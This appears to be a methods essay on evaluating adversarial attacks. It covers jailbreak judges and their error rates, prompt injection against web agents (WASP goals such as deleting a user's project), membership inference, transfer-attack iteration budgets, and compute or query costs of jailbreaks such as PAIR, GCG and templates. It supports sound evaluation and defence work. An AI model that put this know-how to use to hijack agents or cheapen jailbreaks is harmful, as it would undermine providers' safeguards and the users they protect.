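The judge's errors on system A are mostly successful attacks that it misses, while its errors on system B are mostly failed attacks that it counts as successes. Anyone comparing the two reported attack success rates would conclude that B is less safe, when the only difference is in the kind of error the judge makes.

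An evaluator who knows the error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for system B. The correction works only if the error rates were measured on replies like the ones in the test. It also becomes unreliable when the TPR and FPR are close together, because the judge then barely distinguishes successes from failures.

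Changing the judge has reversed real comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an example from Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, who scored the same jailbreak in two ways. A fixed rule gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made Haiku look safer. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

A judge's overall accuracy can look good just because real successes are rare. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels. In one of its two test sets, 73 of the 330 replies are real successes. The judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used jailbreak test, was 85.5% accurate on this set, but a judge that labeled every reply a failure would have been 77.9% accurate.

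Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge counted 85 replies as successful attacks, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. It would report a success rate of 25.8%, close to the true 22.1%. This is partly luck, because the two kinds of mistake happened to offset each other and might not do so on another attack.

StrongREJECT was 93.0% accurate on the same replies. The best judge was JADES, at 95.2%, which breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each one. Mu ran both methods on a different model from the ones their designers had used, so the results suggest that the methods themselves are sound, but not that every version of them will do as well.

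### Requests that were never harmful

A test that asks for harmless things is flawed even if its judge is perfect. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Even without an attack, the requests' success rates were 31% to 52%, depending on the model. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests did not actually break the policies.

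Some of the requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps or asked how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities. Answering one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model could do something instead of telling it to do it. Chu and colleagues had reported their highest success rate, over 80%, in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Reviewing ten requests doesn't establish how many of all 160 were invalid, but it is enough to undermine the claim about political activities.

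Souly and colleagues found other problems in older sets of requests. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions, so that one topic has a disproportionate effect on the result. Another set includes requests for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model presumably doesn't have.

For their own set, they chose 313 requests that leading models refuse when asked directly and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. The one-hour limit makes the answers easier to mark and safer to publish, but it also means that a successful attack saves the attacker an hour at most. A high score on these requests shows that a model's refusals can fail, but it doesn't show that the model offers anything an attacker couldn't find elsewhere.

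### Misclassification between groups

Tests of image classifiers usually count an attack as successful either if it produces any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or only if it produces one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Many attackers want something in between. The ivory seller, for example, would accept any label the site permits. *Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring how often an attack can move an input from one set of classes to any class in another set.

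Suppose a face-recognition lock is trained to recognize 100 employees, five of whom can open the vault. A thief on the staff wants the lock to mistake them for any of the five. An untargeted attack might fool the lock with 90% of the thief's photographs, but in most of those cases the lock could identify the thief as one of the 94 colleagues who can't open the vault either.

Now suppose that a targeted attack works on 10% of the photographs for each of the five people. The thief's real chance of opening the vault could be anywhere from 10%, if the attack works on the same photographs every time, to 50%, if it works on different photographs for each person. The average of the five targeted results would be 10% in every case, so it can't be used to work out the thief's chance.

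An evaluator could run a separate attack for every target class and check whether any works, but this is slow when there are many targets. Lin and colleagues designed attacks that aim at the whole group at once. With N target classes, these attacks reached similar success rates using as little as 1/N of the computation.

### Prompt injections that start but don't finish

A prompt injection may divert a model without achieving the attacker's goal. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested this on web agents, which are models that click and type on websites for a user. It used working copies of GitLab, a code-sharing site, and of a forum like Reddit, where the attacker could only post ordinary text, as any member could. The 21 attacker goals included deleting the user's project and gaining access to their code. By contrast, some earlier tests counted an attack as successful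 if the agent printed a harmless phrase.

The researchers separately recorded whether an agent began to follow the injected instructions and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Depending on the agent, it began to follow the instructions between 16% and 86% of the time but achieved the goal only between 0% and 17% of the time. OpenAI's o1 model, for example, began to follow them in 85.7% of cases and achieved the goal in 16.7%.

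An attacker who wants a project deleted gains nothing if the agent opens the settings page and then gets lost. The lower figure is the right one by that standard. But Evtimov and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' limited abilities rather than to resistance, and the models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025. A more capable agent that was equally easy to divert would probably complete the attack more often.

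Someone testing a defence may prefer to count any diversion from the user's task as a successful attack, which gives a higher success rate than counting only completed attacks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) takes this more cautious approach when it tests a defence with WASP. A defence that blocks every diversion also blocks every completed attack, so it does not depend on the agent being too incompetent to finish the attack.

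An attack may also fail because the agent never read it. One of WASP's user tasks is to comment on a reported problem, saying that someone is working on it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can do this without reading the problem's description, which contains the attacker's text. The paper substitutes a task in which the right comment depends on the description.

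### Identifying anyone with confidence

An attacker uses membership inference to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, which could reveal, for instance, that someone was a patient at the clinic that supplied the data. Researchers used to report the attack's average accuracy, which is 50% for random guessing when half the records tested are members of the training set. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022) objected that this average doesn't show whether an attacker can identify any member with confidence.

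"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the first exposes some people with certainty, while the second is practically useless.

One proposed metric for membership inference attacks is the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. The true-positive rate is the share of members (examples in the model's training data) that the attack correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Given 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it will flag about 50 members and one non-member, so nearly all the examples it flags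 are members.

Even this measure depends on how many non-members there are. With 100,000 non-members, the same attack would wrongly identify about 100 people as members, two-thirds of all the people it identified. The evaluator should therefore set the false-positive rate low enough for the population the attacker would search.

Carlini and colleagues found that most earlier attacks did poorly by this standard. Their own attack, LiRA, was about ten times as powerful at low false-positive rates. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) argue that a rate for the whole dataset can still hide the risk to the most vulnerable individual records. They retested five defences with stronger attacks, focusing on those records, and found that the original evaluations had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten.

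In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that did better than chance overall. But when they retrained the model with different random choices, many of the attack's verdicts on individual records were no more stable than a coin flip.

### Writing the criterion and checking the judge

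These steps draw mainly on the recommendations of Nguyen and colleagues and of Chouldechova and colleagues:

1. Write down what the attacker would have after a success. For harassment, an abusive message may be enough in itself. For technical instructions, the answer has to be correct and complete enough to use.
2. Decide the borderline cases before looking at any results. These include partial answers, answers inside a story, and agents that begin a harmful action without finishing it.
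3. Check every request against the policy it is supposed to break, and send it to the target without any attack. If the model answers anyway, the attack deserves no credit for that answer.
4. Use a different judge from the one that guides the attack. PAIR, for example, uses a judge to decide when to stop, and may find replies that please that judge without helping an attacker.
5. Have people label a sample of replies for each combination of attack and target, without telling them which attack or model produced each reply. The sample should include replies that the judge passed and replies that it rejected.
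6. Report the judge's error rates separately for each combination. If an attack gets several attempts at each goal, check the judge on the whole procedure, because every attempt is another chance for a false positive.
7. Run the judge twice on the same replies, and again after changing only their formatting, to see whether its verdicts are stable. Repeat the human check if the judge's underlying model, the language or the type of request changes.

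Labelling both passed and rejected replies also gives a direct estimate of the true success rate. Suppose an attack produces 600 replies, one for each goal, and the judge passes 240 (40%). People label 100 of the passed replies and find 80 real successes. They also label 100 of the rejected replies and find five real successes. The estimated success rate is then 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 35%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

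Human labelling can be expensive. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on their 1,361 human-rated replies. At that price, labelling 200 replies for every combination of eight attacks and three targets would cost about $8,800, and more if the labellers had to be chemists or security experts. An evaluator who can't afford this could label only the replies that decide the conclusion, such as those from the two top-ranked attacks.

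## Iteration counts and when to stop an attack

After defining success, an evaluator must decide how long each attack may run. Researchers working on image classifiers usually give every attack the same number of iterations. The choice is hardest for transfer attacks, because the attacker runs every iteration on their own surrogate model and gets no feedback from the target.

Untargeted attacks usually run for ten iterations. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) traces this number to the paper on MI-FGSM, an iterative form of FGSM with momentum, which later papers copied. Researchers also worried that a longer attack would overfit, as *Investigating Top k White Box and Transferable Black Box Attack* (2022) explains, meaning that it would exploit quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. Targeted attacks had no such standard, but the MI-FGSM paper used 40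 iterations for them.

Comparing attacks at an equal iteration count can be unfair, because one attack may do far more computation per iteration than another, or need many more iterations to reach its best result.

### Iterations of unequal cost

A forward pass runs an image through a model to get its prediction, and a backward pass calculates the gradient. The simplest iterative attacks need one of each per iteration. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) describes an attack that needs two forward passes per iteration and three others that need at least five. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) describes an attack that runs 20 inner iterations in each outer one, so ten outer iterations contain 200 inner ones.

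Some white-box attacks also calculate how every input feature affects the score of every class. The computation required grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of classes. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) says researchers have largely overlooked this computation.

Unequal costs can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, attack A takes four seconds per iteration and attack B takes one.

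| Iterations | A: success | A: time | B: success | B: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 40 s | 15% | 10 s |
| 20 | 45% | 80 s | 28% | 20 s |
| 40 | 60% | 160 s | 45% | 40 s |
| 80 | 68% | 320 s | 62% | 80 s |
| 160 | 72% | 640 s | 70% | 160 s |

A has the higher success rate in every row. But an attacker with 40 seconds per image can run ten iterations of A, for a 30% success rate, or 40 iterations of B, for 45%. B also leads by 62% to 45% at 80 seconds and by 70% to 60% at 160 seconds. If B improves no further after that, A overtakes it between 320 and 640 seconds.

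### Attacks that converge slowly

An attack has converged when more iterations no longer raise its success rate. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, showed how much a comparison can mislead before that point. They tested targeted attacks that differed only in the loss, the quantity that the attack tries to reduce at each step. The standard choice is cross-entropy. If p is the surrogate's probability for the attacker's chosen class, the gradient of this loss with respect to that class's raw score is

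p − 1

As the surrogate's confidence p approaches 1, the gradient approaches zero and the attack stalls. The logit loss uses the raw score, so its gradient is always −1 and the attack can keep improving. Another alternative, Po+Trip, makes the gradient grow as the attack proceeds.

The table shows the success rates when they prepared images on one network, ResNet-50, and tried them on another, DenseNet-121.

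| Loss | 20 iterations | 100 iterations | 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Po+Trip | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

After 20 iterations, a common limit at the time, the success rates of the cross-entropy, Po+Trip and logit losses are within three points of each other. After 300, the logit loss is 30 points ahead of cross-entropy. In another test, which used several surrogates at once, Po+Trip was ahead at 20 iterations, with 56.8% against 51.6% for cross-entropy, but behind at 100, with 84.4% against 87.7%. Researchers had considered targeted transfer attacks extremely difficult and had turned to methods that train extra models for each target class. Zhao, Liu and Larson argue that simple attacks had looked weak mainly because researchers stopped them too early.

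*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) contains a similar reversal for RAP, a method that is added to existing attacks. Adding RAP to the Admix attack lowered the success rate from 1.4% to 0.6% at ten iterations but raised it from 5.8% to 17.1% at 400.

The usual advice, given in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), is to plot attack success against iterations until the curve flattens, and to check that doubling the number of iterations doesn't raise the success rate. The paper adds that few realistic attackers could compute 100 iterations but not 1,000.

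### Giving each attack the same time

Suya and colleagues tested what happens when attacks run past the conventional limits. They chose 11 transfer attacks with a wide range of running times and prepared them on four surrogate models together, none of which was a target. They used 100 photographs from the standard ImageNet collection that the targets classified correctly without an attack. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels.

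In the targeted tests, the researchers first ran every attack for 100 iterations instead of the conventional 40, and tested the images on the target after each iteration. Most attacks kept improving beyond 40 iterations. They then ran every attack for 30 minutes on each batch of five images, regardless of how many iterations it completed.

With enough iterations, the success rate of MIDI-FGSM, an attack that combines momentum with random resizing of the image, rose from under 20% to nearly 80% against the target model DenseNet201. It reached that level in less time than the slower Admix-FGSM took to run 40 iterations. SMIMI-FGSM, the strongest attack in most of the tests, had less room to improve, and its success rate rose from about 75% to about 85%.

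The longer runs also changed which attack an adversary should prefer. At equal iteration counts, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, which combines gradient information from different regions of the image, and it still did worse at 100 iterations. But MIDI-FGSM ran nearly twice as fast, so it could complete more iterations in the same time and did better on that basis.

With 100 images, a success rate near 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. MIDI-FGSM's rise of roughly 60 points is far too large to be chance, but the ranking of two attacks with similar success rates is less certain. The time limit of thirty minutes for five images allowed six minutes per image. Someone attacking a single photograph can easily spend that long, but preparing 10,000 images at that rate would take the same computer about six weeks.

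Suya and colleagues found another reversal among attacks that receive only the target's label for each query. BayesOpt chooses each query carefully, which takes a lot of local computation, while RayS searches quickly but uses more queries. BayesOpt succeeded more often when queries were limited, but RayS succeeded much more often for the same running time. A slower attack doesn't necessarily save queries, however, because the fast Square Attack beat a version of BayesOpt on both measures when the target returned scores for all its labels.

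### What the surrogate can't reveal

Someone running a transfer attack has to decide when to stop by looking at the surrogate. In the tests by Suya and colleagues, following the obvious rule of stopping once the surrogate gives the wrong answer would have ended the attack much too early. Success on the surrogates reached 100% almost at once, while success on the target was still low and would rise much further with more iterations.

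More recent results also show that an attack can succeed more often than another on the surrogate but less often on other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, prepared untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 and tested them on that model and 12 other models and defences. Ten iterations of I-FGSM, the basic iterative version of FGSM, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, compared with 49.2% for single-step FGSM, but FGSM fooled each of the other 12 more often.

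An attacker could instead wait until the loss on the surrogate stops improving. Suya and colleagues tracked this loss for SMIMI-FGSM in two settings. In the targeted attack on DenseNet201, success on the target model levelled off after roughly 500 to 750 seconds, while the surrogate loss kept improving slightly. Waiting would have wasted some time but done little harm. In an untargeted attack on an Inception-v3 model trained to resist attacks, success peaked at around ten iterations, but the surrogate loss kept improving until the end of the run, so an attacker following the same rule would have stopped much too late. They advise against relying on either signal and leave finding a better one to future work.

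Later papers disagree about how often extra iterations do harm. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that extra iterations can reduce the success of attacks that use momentum and similar techniques. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) runs attacks with momentum for ten iterations and other attacks for 200, because attacks with momentum get worse with more iterations. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) reports that I-FGSM, which has no momentum, also transfers less well as iterations increase on models that process sound and video. On image classifiers, *Investigating Top k White Box and Transferable Black Box Attack* found instead that I-FGSM transferred better with more iterations and eventually beat FGSM.

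Step size may explain part of the disagreement. Researchers often set the step to ε/T, where ε is the largest change allowed to a pixel and T is the number of iterations. A pixel then reaches the limit only if all T steps push it in the same direction, and doubling T halves every step. If T grows but the step stays fixed, more pixels can reach the limit, which makes the attack stronger. Suya and colleagues based the step on the conventional count of 40, so their longer runs allowed larger total changes as well as more refinement. Researchers should therefore report the step size with the iteration count.

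### Choosing the best iteration afterwards

A transfer attack's success rate can fall as its iteration budget grows, unlike that of an attack that queries the target. An image may fool the target after 200 iterations but not after 300. The attacker can't find the best iteration without submitting several versions of the image and seeing the replies, which would turn the transfer attack into one that uses queries.

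An evaluator sees the target's replies and can easily give the attack credit for knowledge the attacker wouldn't have. Suppose 75 of 100 images fool the target after 200 iterations and 75 after 300, with 65 images in both groups. An attacker who uses either stopping point for every image gets 75%. Counting an image if it worked at either point gives 75 + 75 − 65 = 85%, which no attacker could reach with one submission per image.

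Reporting only the highest success rate on the curve is a milder form of the same mistake. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests an attack on six commercial models that accept both images and text. Average success was 69.5% at 100 iterations, 85.5% at 300, 82.5% at 400 and 84.5% at 500. The paper uses 300 as its default, partly because it had the highest average and partly because it requires less computation than longer runs. The 85.5% therefore has the advantage of an iteration count chosen using the targets' answers. An attacker who chose 400 in advance would have lost only three percentage points, but one who chose 100 would have lost 16.

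It is fairer to choose the stopping point on one set of images and models and report the result on another. *LGV* (2022) used success on validation images to fix its iteration count at 50. The older attack it was compared with had roughly reached its maximum success by then, so the choice didn't favour the new method. A real attacker with several local models could similarly hold one back as a practice target, although the real target might behave quite differently if it was trained to resist attacks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of success against iteration count, which lets readers see how much the result depends on the stopping point.

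### Tests that are too easy

Even with a well-chosen stopping point, a test can't distinguish two attacks that both succeed on nearly every image. Almost all the attacks Suya and colleagues tested had success rates close to 100% in untargeted tests on ordinary models. When they halved the permitted pixel change, some attacks fell below 60%. Against a model trained to resist attacks, the success rates of the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points. SMIMI-FGSM did well in most of the hard tests, but two other attacks beat it against a different resistant model.

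An easy test can also favour the wrong attack. Zhao, Liu and Larson varied the difficulty of a targeted attack by changing the target class. The easiest target was the class the model ranked second for the original image, and the hardest was the one it ranked last out of 1,000. They also tried their attacks on 100 images with Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. The table gives the success rates for the three losses.

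| Test | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-ranked class | 89.9% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| Last-ranked class | 25.1% | 38.2% | 52.8% |
| Google Cloud Vision, untargeted | 51% | 44% | 51% |
| Google Cloud Vision, targeted | 7% | 8% | 18% |

Cross-entropy is the best loss when the target is the second-ranked class and the worst when the target is the last-ranked class. On Google's service, it ties with the logit loss in the untargeted test but succeeds less than half as often in the targeted test.

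A hard test reveals more about the attacks, but it may not match the attacker's goals and constraints. The ivory seller from the threat-model form accepts any permitted label and doesn't mind visible changes. A test that requires one specific label and allows only tiny pixel changes would therefore understate the danger to the marketplace. An evaluator can use hard settings to choose the strongest attack, then measure the risk in a setting that matches the threat model.

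### AttackBench

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, standardised the budget for white-box attacks by limiting passes through the model instead of iterations. Each attack gets 2,000 passes per image, forward and backward combined, which allows 1,000 iterations of a simple attack and fewer of one that needs more passes per iteration. The software counts the passes and halts any attack that exceeds its budget. It then uses the best image found so far, even if a later iteration produced a worse one. This is fair in a white-box test because the attacker has the target model and can check every version against it.

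AttackBench scores an attack by how small a change it needs to fool the model. It plots the share of images that the model still classifies correctly against the size of change allowed, and an effective attack brings this curve down quickly. The benchmark also builds a composite attack by taking, for every image, the smallest successful change that any tested attack found. The score, called optimality, is

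(R − area under the attack's curve) / (R − area under the composite's curve)

R is the model's accuracy on unaltered images multiplied by the smallest change at which the composite fools the model on every image. If R is 9, the attack's area is 5 and the composite's is 4, the score is (9 − 5) / (9 − 4) = 0.8, or 80%. An attack that always matched the composite would score 100%. Cinà and colleagues average the score over several models, so an attack can't rank highly by working well against only one.

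In a test of 102 implementations of 20 attacks, different versions of the same attack could get very different scores. On small images from the CIFAR-10 collection, the original code for the APGD attack scored 90.9% in one category, while the version in ART, a popular software library, scored 26%. ART's version made five random starts by default, while the original made one. The extra starts used up the budget before the attack had looked for smaller changes.

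Without a common budget, extra starts would normally help an attack, because it can keep the best of several results. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, describes restarts and built-in searches for better settings as unfair advantages when nobody limits the computation. An evaluator should count both toward the attack's budget and report the number of starts.

Tuning can be unequal in less visible ways. DI, an early transfer attack, randomly resizes the image at each iteration. Its successors averaged over several altered copies of the image, but their papers compared them with a version of DI that used only one. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues gave all the attacks the same number of copies, DI beat every later attack of its type, so much of the apparent progress had come from the additional copies.

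AttackBench mostly keeps each implementation's default settings, which treats all attacks alike but can give a good attack a low score if its defaults are poor. On ImageNet, one version of APGD scored 97%, while the original, which uses a different loss by default, scored 39.1% in the same category. A low score may therefore reflect the implementation rather than the algorithm.

### The case for counting iterations

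Running time depends on the code as well as the hardware. BIM and PGD are the same algorithm except that PGD starts from a random point, as Sheatsley and colleagues explain. In one set of AttackBench's CIFAR-10 tests, both used about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes, but BIM took 692 seconds and PGD took 282. The two implementations came from different software libraries, though other jobs on the shared cluster may also have affected the times. Suya and colleagues avoided such interference by running one experiment at a time on their machine, but their rankings still depend on its graphics card and on how efficiently they programmed each attack.

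New hardware may not speed up every attack equally. In the invented example, suppose attack A examines several copies of an image in each iteration, and a larger graphics card can process them together. A might then take two seconds per iteration, while B still takes one. With 40 seconds per image, the two attacks would tie at 45%. With 160 seconds, B would lead by only 70% to 68%, compared with 70% to 60% before.

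The sensible course is to publish success at each iteration, which doesn't depend on the machine, together with the time per iteration, the hardware and the number of passes. Readers can then work out the ranking for their own deadline and equipment. (Passes, target calls and money can also serve as the budget itself.)

The running-time results of Suya and colleagues date from 2023 and come from a small set of image classifiers, so the exact rankings may not hold for newer attacks. Wang and colleagues tested more than 100 transfer attacks and found that some failed to beat older baselines under equal settings. They used ten iterations for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones, so their results can't be used to check the rankings by running time. They also note that the gains of many recent attacks come from extra computation, and ask future authors to report how much they used.

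## Choosing a unit of cost

Running time is a sensible budget for an attacker with one computer and a deadline. But someone trying to jailbreak a commercial chatbot pays the provider for each reply, may run a second model to rewrite their prompts, and can lose their account. The evaluator has to decide which of these costs to count, and the choice can change which attack looks best.

### Five units

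| Unit | What it captures | What it misses | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | How long the attacker waits | Differences in hardware and code | Attacks that run in parallel |
| Arithmetic operations (FLOPs) | Total computation, on any machine | Prices and the risk of detection | Templates and other attacks that search little |
| Target calls | Exposure to the provider's limits and monitoring | Work on the attacker's own machine | Attacks that prepare each prompt carefully |
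| Calls to the attacker's own model | Effort spent on rewriting prompts | Everything spent on the target | Templates and random variations, which need none |
| Money | The attacker's bill | Unpaid labour and lost accounts | Attacks that need few replies from expensive models |

The part of an attack that takes the most time may not be the part that costs the most money. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models via Semantic Triggers* (2026) describes an attack that takes about 190 seconds, roughly 150 of which are spent running the attacker's own model on a single graphics card. A similar attack in *The Trojan Example* (2025) also rewrites a request with one model and sends it to another. Each round costs $0.00010 for the rewriting and $0.00358 for the query to the target, GPT-4o, so the query accounts for 97% of the cost.

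Prices also depend on the provider's business decisions. At the rates in the paper on reasoning models, a reply from Qwen2.5-Max costs about three times as much as an equally long one from DeepSeek R1. An evaluator who measures cost only in money could therefore mistake an expensive model for a secure one.

The unit can even change how an attacker should run the same attack. In Best-of-N, for example, the attacker can ask for one reply or several to each random variation of the request. N variations with M replies each take N × M target calls. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) proves that one reply per variation is the best choice when the unit is target calls, because a variation that has failed once is, on average, less likely to succeed on the next try than a new one.

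In FLOPs the answer is different, because the model can process a variation once and reuse that work for several replies. If processing a variation costs as much as r replies, the total cost is

N × (r + M)

With r = 1, the best number of replies per variation in the paper's fitted model is about four. An attacker with enough compute for 100 replies could try 50 variations with one reply each, for 50 replies in total, or 20 variations with four replies each, for 80 in total.

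### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure cost in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are the individual calculations a computer performs when it runs a model. The count doesn't depend on the hardware, and it allows them to add up the work of different models. They estimate the cost of passing text through a model as

FLOPs ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

They compare a template attack called JailBroken with PAIR and GCG. JailBroken picks one of eight disguises at random at each step. In all three attacks, a step includes one reply from the target and one verdict from a judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The costs of a step are

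template step = reply + verdict

PAIR step = reply + verdict + rewriting by the attacker's model

GCG step = reply + verdict + 131 passes over the prompt

At each step, GCG tests 128 possible token replacements, using one pass through the model for each, and Ehghaghi and colleagues count the gradient calculation as three more passes. For a target with 7 billion parameters, generating a 250-token reply takes 2 × 7 billion × 250 operations, or 3.5 trillion (3.5 TFLOPs). With a 100-token prompt, the 131 passes in one GCG step take about 183 TFLOPs.

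Each attack ran for up to ten steps on each of 200 HarmBench requests, stopping as soon as the judge recorded a success. A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average FLOPs spent per request.

Compute to 50% risk is the average compute used per request at the smallest tested step limit at which the attack succeeds on at least half the requests. If the attack doesn't reach that success rate within ten steps, the value is infinite.

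Average efficiency is meant to measure an attacker's success per unit of computation. The printed formula divides the area under the curve of success rate against computation by the total computation, which gives an average success rate, not a rate per TFLOP. The published values are consistent with dividing by the total a second time. Suppose the success rate rises linearly from zero to 50% at 20 TFLOPs, and then to 70% at 40 TFLOPs. The area is 20 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.60 = 17. Dividing by 40 gives an average success rate of 0.425, and dividing by 40 again gives about 0.0106 per TFLOP, or 10.6 in the researchers' units of thousandths.

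The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

| Attack | Success within ten steps | Compute to 50% risk | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 94% | 22.8 TFLOPs | 23.0 |
| PAIR | 97% | 38.9 TFLOPs | 13.6 |
| GCG | 73% | 399.7 TFLOPs | 1.3 |

PAIR had the highest success rate, but the templates needed about 40% less computation to reach a 50% success rate. On a second set of requests, JailbreakBench, PAIR led by one point (94% to 93%) and needed more than twice the computation. The templates needed the least computation to reach 50% on all nine models that the researchers attacked directly, although PAIR finished with the higher success rate on three of them.

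An attack can have a high average efficiency score even if it fails on most requests. GCG strings prepared on a model with half a billion parameters succeeded on only 15% of requests when tried on Qwen3-8B. Their efficiency score was 4.9, nearly four times what GCG scored on Qwen2.5-7B, where its success rate was 73%. The targets differ, so these results don't fairly compare the two attacks.

The ten-step limit also restricts what the curves can show. According to the step formulas, ten steps of GCG on a 7-billion-parameter model use well over 1,800 TFLOPs, many times more than ten template steps. The researchers measured each attack's computation but didn't give the attacks equal amounts. Evaluators often run GCG for hundreds of steps, so an infinite value here doesn't mean the model would resist a GCG attack of normal length.

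### Did safety training raise the cost?

Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training.

| Attack | Compute to 50% risk, original model | Compute to 50% risk, safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 21.2 TFLOPs | 24.5 TFLOPs |
| PAIR | 31.3 TFLOPs | 44.8 TFLOPs |
| GCG | Never reached | 189.0 TFLOPs |

The training made the templates and PAIR more expensive but made GCG easier. GCG's success rate within ten steps rose from 36% to 67%, and the same pattern appeared on JailbreakBench. The researchers suggest that the training used attacks written in ordinary language, which didn't prepare the model for GCG's odd strings of tokens. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

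An attacker who can choose freely would use the templates on either model, so the safety training raised that attacker's cost by about 16%. On the safety-trained model, GCG still costs almost eight times as much as the templates, so its improvement matters mainly to attackers whose goals the templates can't achieve.

The computation an attack needs also depends on the topic. On the safety-trained model, the templates needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% on harassment as on cybercrime. The average over all topics would badly mislead a company worried about cybercrime.

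### Who pays for the judge?

The published totals don't match the paper's token counts for the judge, which are about 1,800 to 2,200 per verdict. By the formula, one verdict from a model with 8 billion parameters would take 29 to 35 TFLOPs. That is more than the total of 22.8 TFLOPs that the templates supposedly need to reach 50% on Qwen2.5-7B.

The totals must include some compute for judging. The templates needed 8.2 TFLOPs on the smallest target, which has half a billion parameters, but ten replies from that model would take only about 3 TFLOPs. A judge that reads around 500 tokens, at 8 TFLOPs per verdict, would fit the totals much better. The difference changes how much more compute a GCG step seems to take than a template step. The figures below again assume a target with 7 billion parameters, 250-token replies and 100-token prompts.

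| Tokens the judge reads | Template step | GCG step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 35.5 TFLOPs | 218.9 TFLOPs | 6 |
| 500 | 11.5 TFLOPs | 194.9 TFLOPs | 17 |
| Judge not counted | 3.5 TFLOPs | 186.9 TFLOPs | 53 |

GCG is far more expensive in every row, so that conclusion is safe. The size of the gap is not.

How compute is counted also affects the paper's results for larger models. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the 7-billion-parameter one, the compute needed to reach 50% success rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for the templates. If the judge reads 500 tokens, a GCG step takes about nine times as much compute on the larger model, so the number of steps needed only roughly doubled. The template figure rose less partly because the judge, which accounts for most of the compute in a template step, stays the same size. GCG seems less effective against the larger model, since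 success within ten steps fell from 99% to 73%, but much of the 20-fold increase comes from the extra compute needed to run a bigger model.

An evaluator should charge the attacker for a judge's verdicts only if the attack uses them to choose its next prompt or decide when to stop, and should list the cost of scoring the experiment separately. PAIR needs a judge of some kind because it passes the verdict to the model that rewrites the prompt, but someone trying templates can read the replies and stop when one is useful. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) used a model to assess every reply, which took about $400 of roughly $600 in fees. Charging the judging fees to the attacker would triple the apparent price of the attacks.

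### Counting calls to the target

He and colleagues reject FLOPs as the main unit for black-box attacks because outsiders usually can't work out how much computation a closed model uses. They also point out that two attacks can use the same number of FLOPs but send very different numbers of queries to the target. The number of queries matters because the provider may notice them, while it can't see computation on the attacker's own computer.

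Their alternative is to count target calls. Each reply the target generates counts as one call, even if it is a refusal or part of a batch. Calls during an attack's warm-up count too. The researchers record calls to the attacker's own model separately.

TAP does better than Best-of-N against the small Llama model at five target calls, but worse at 100. An attacker who has to pay for the second model that TAP needs might choose Best-of-N even with a budget of five target calls.

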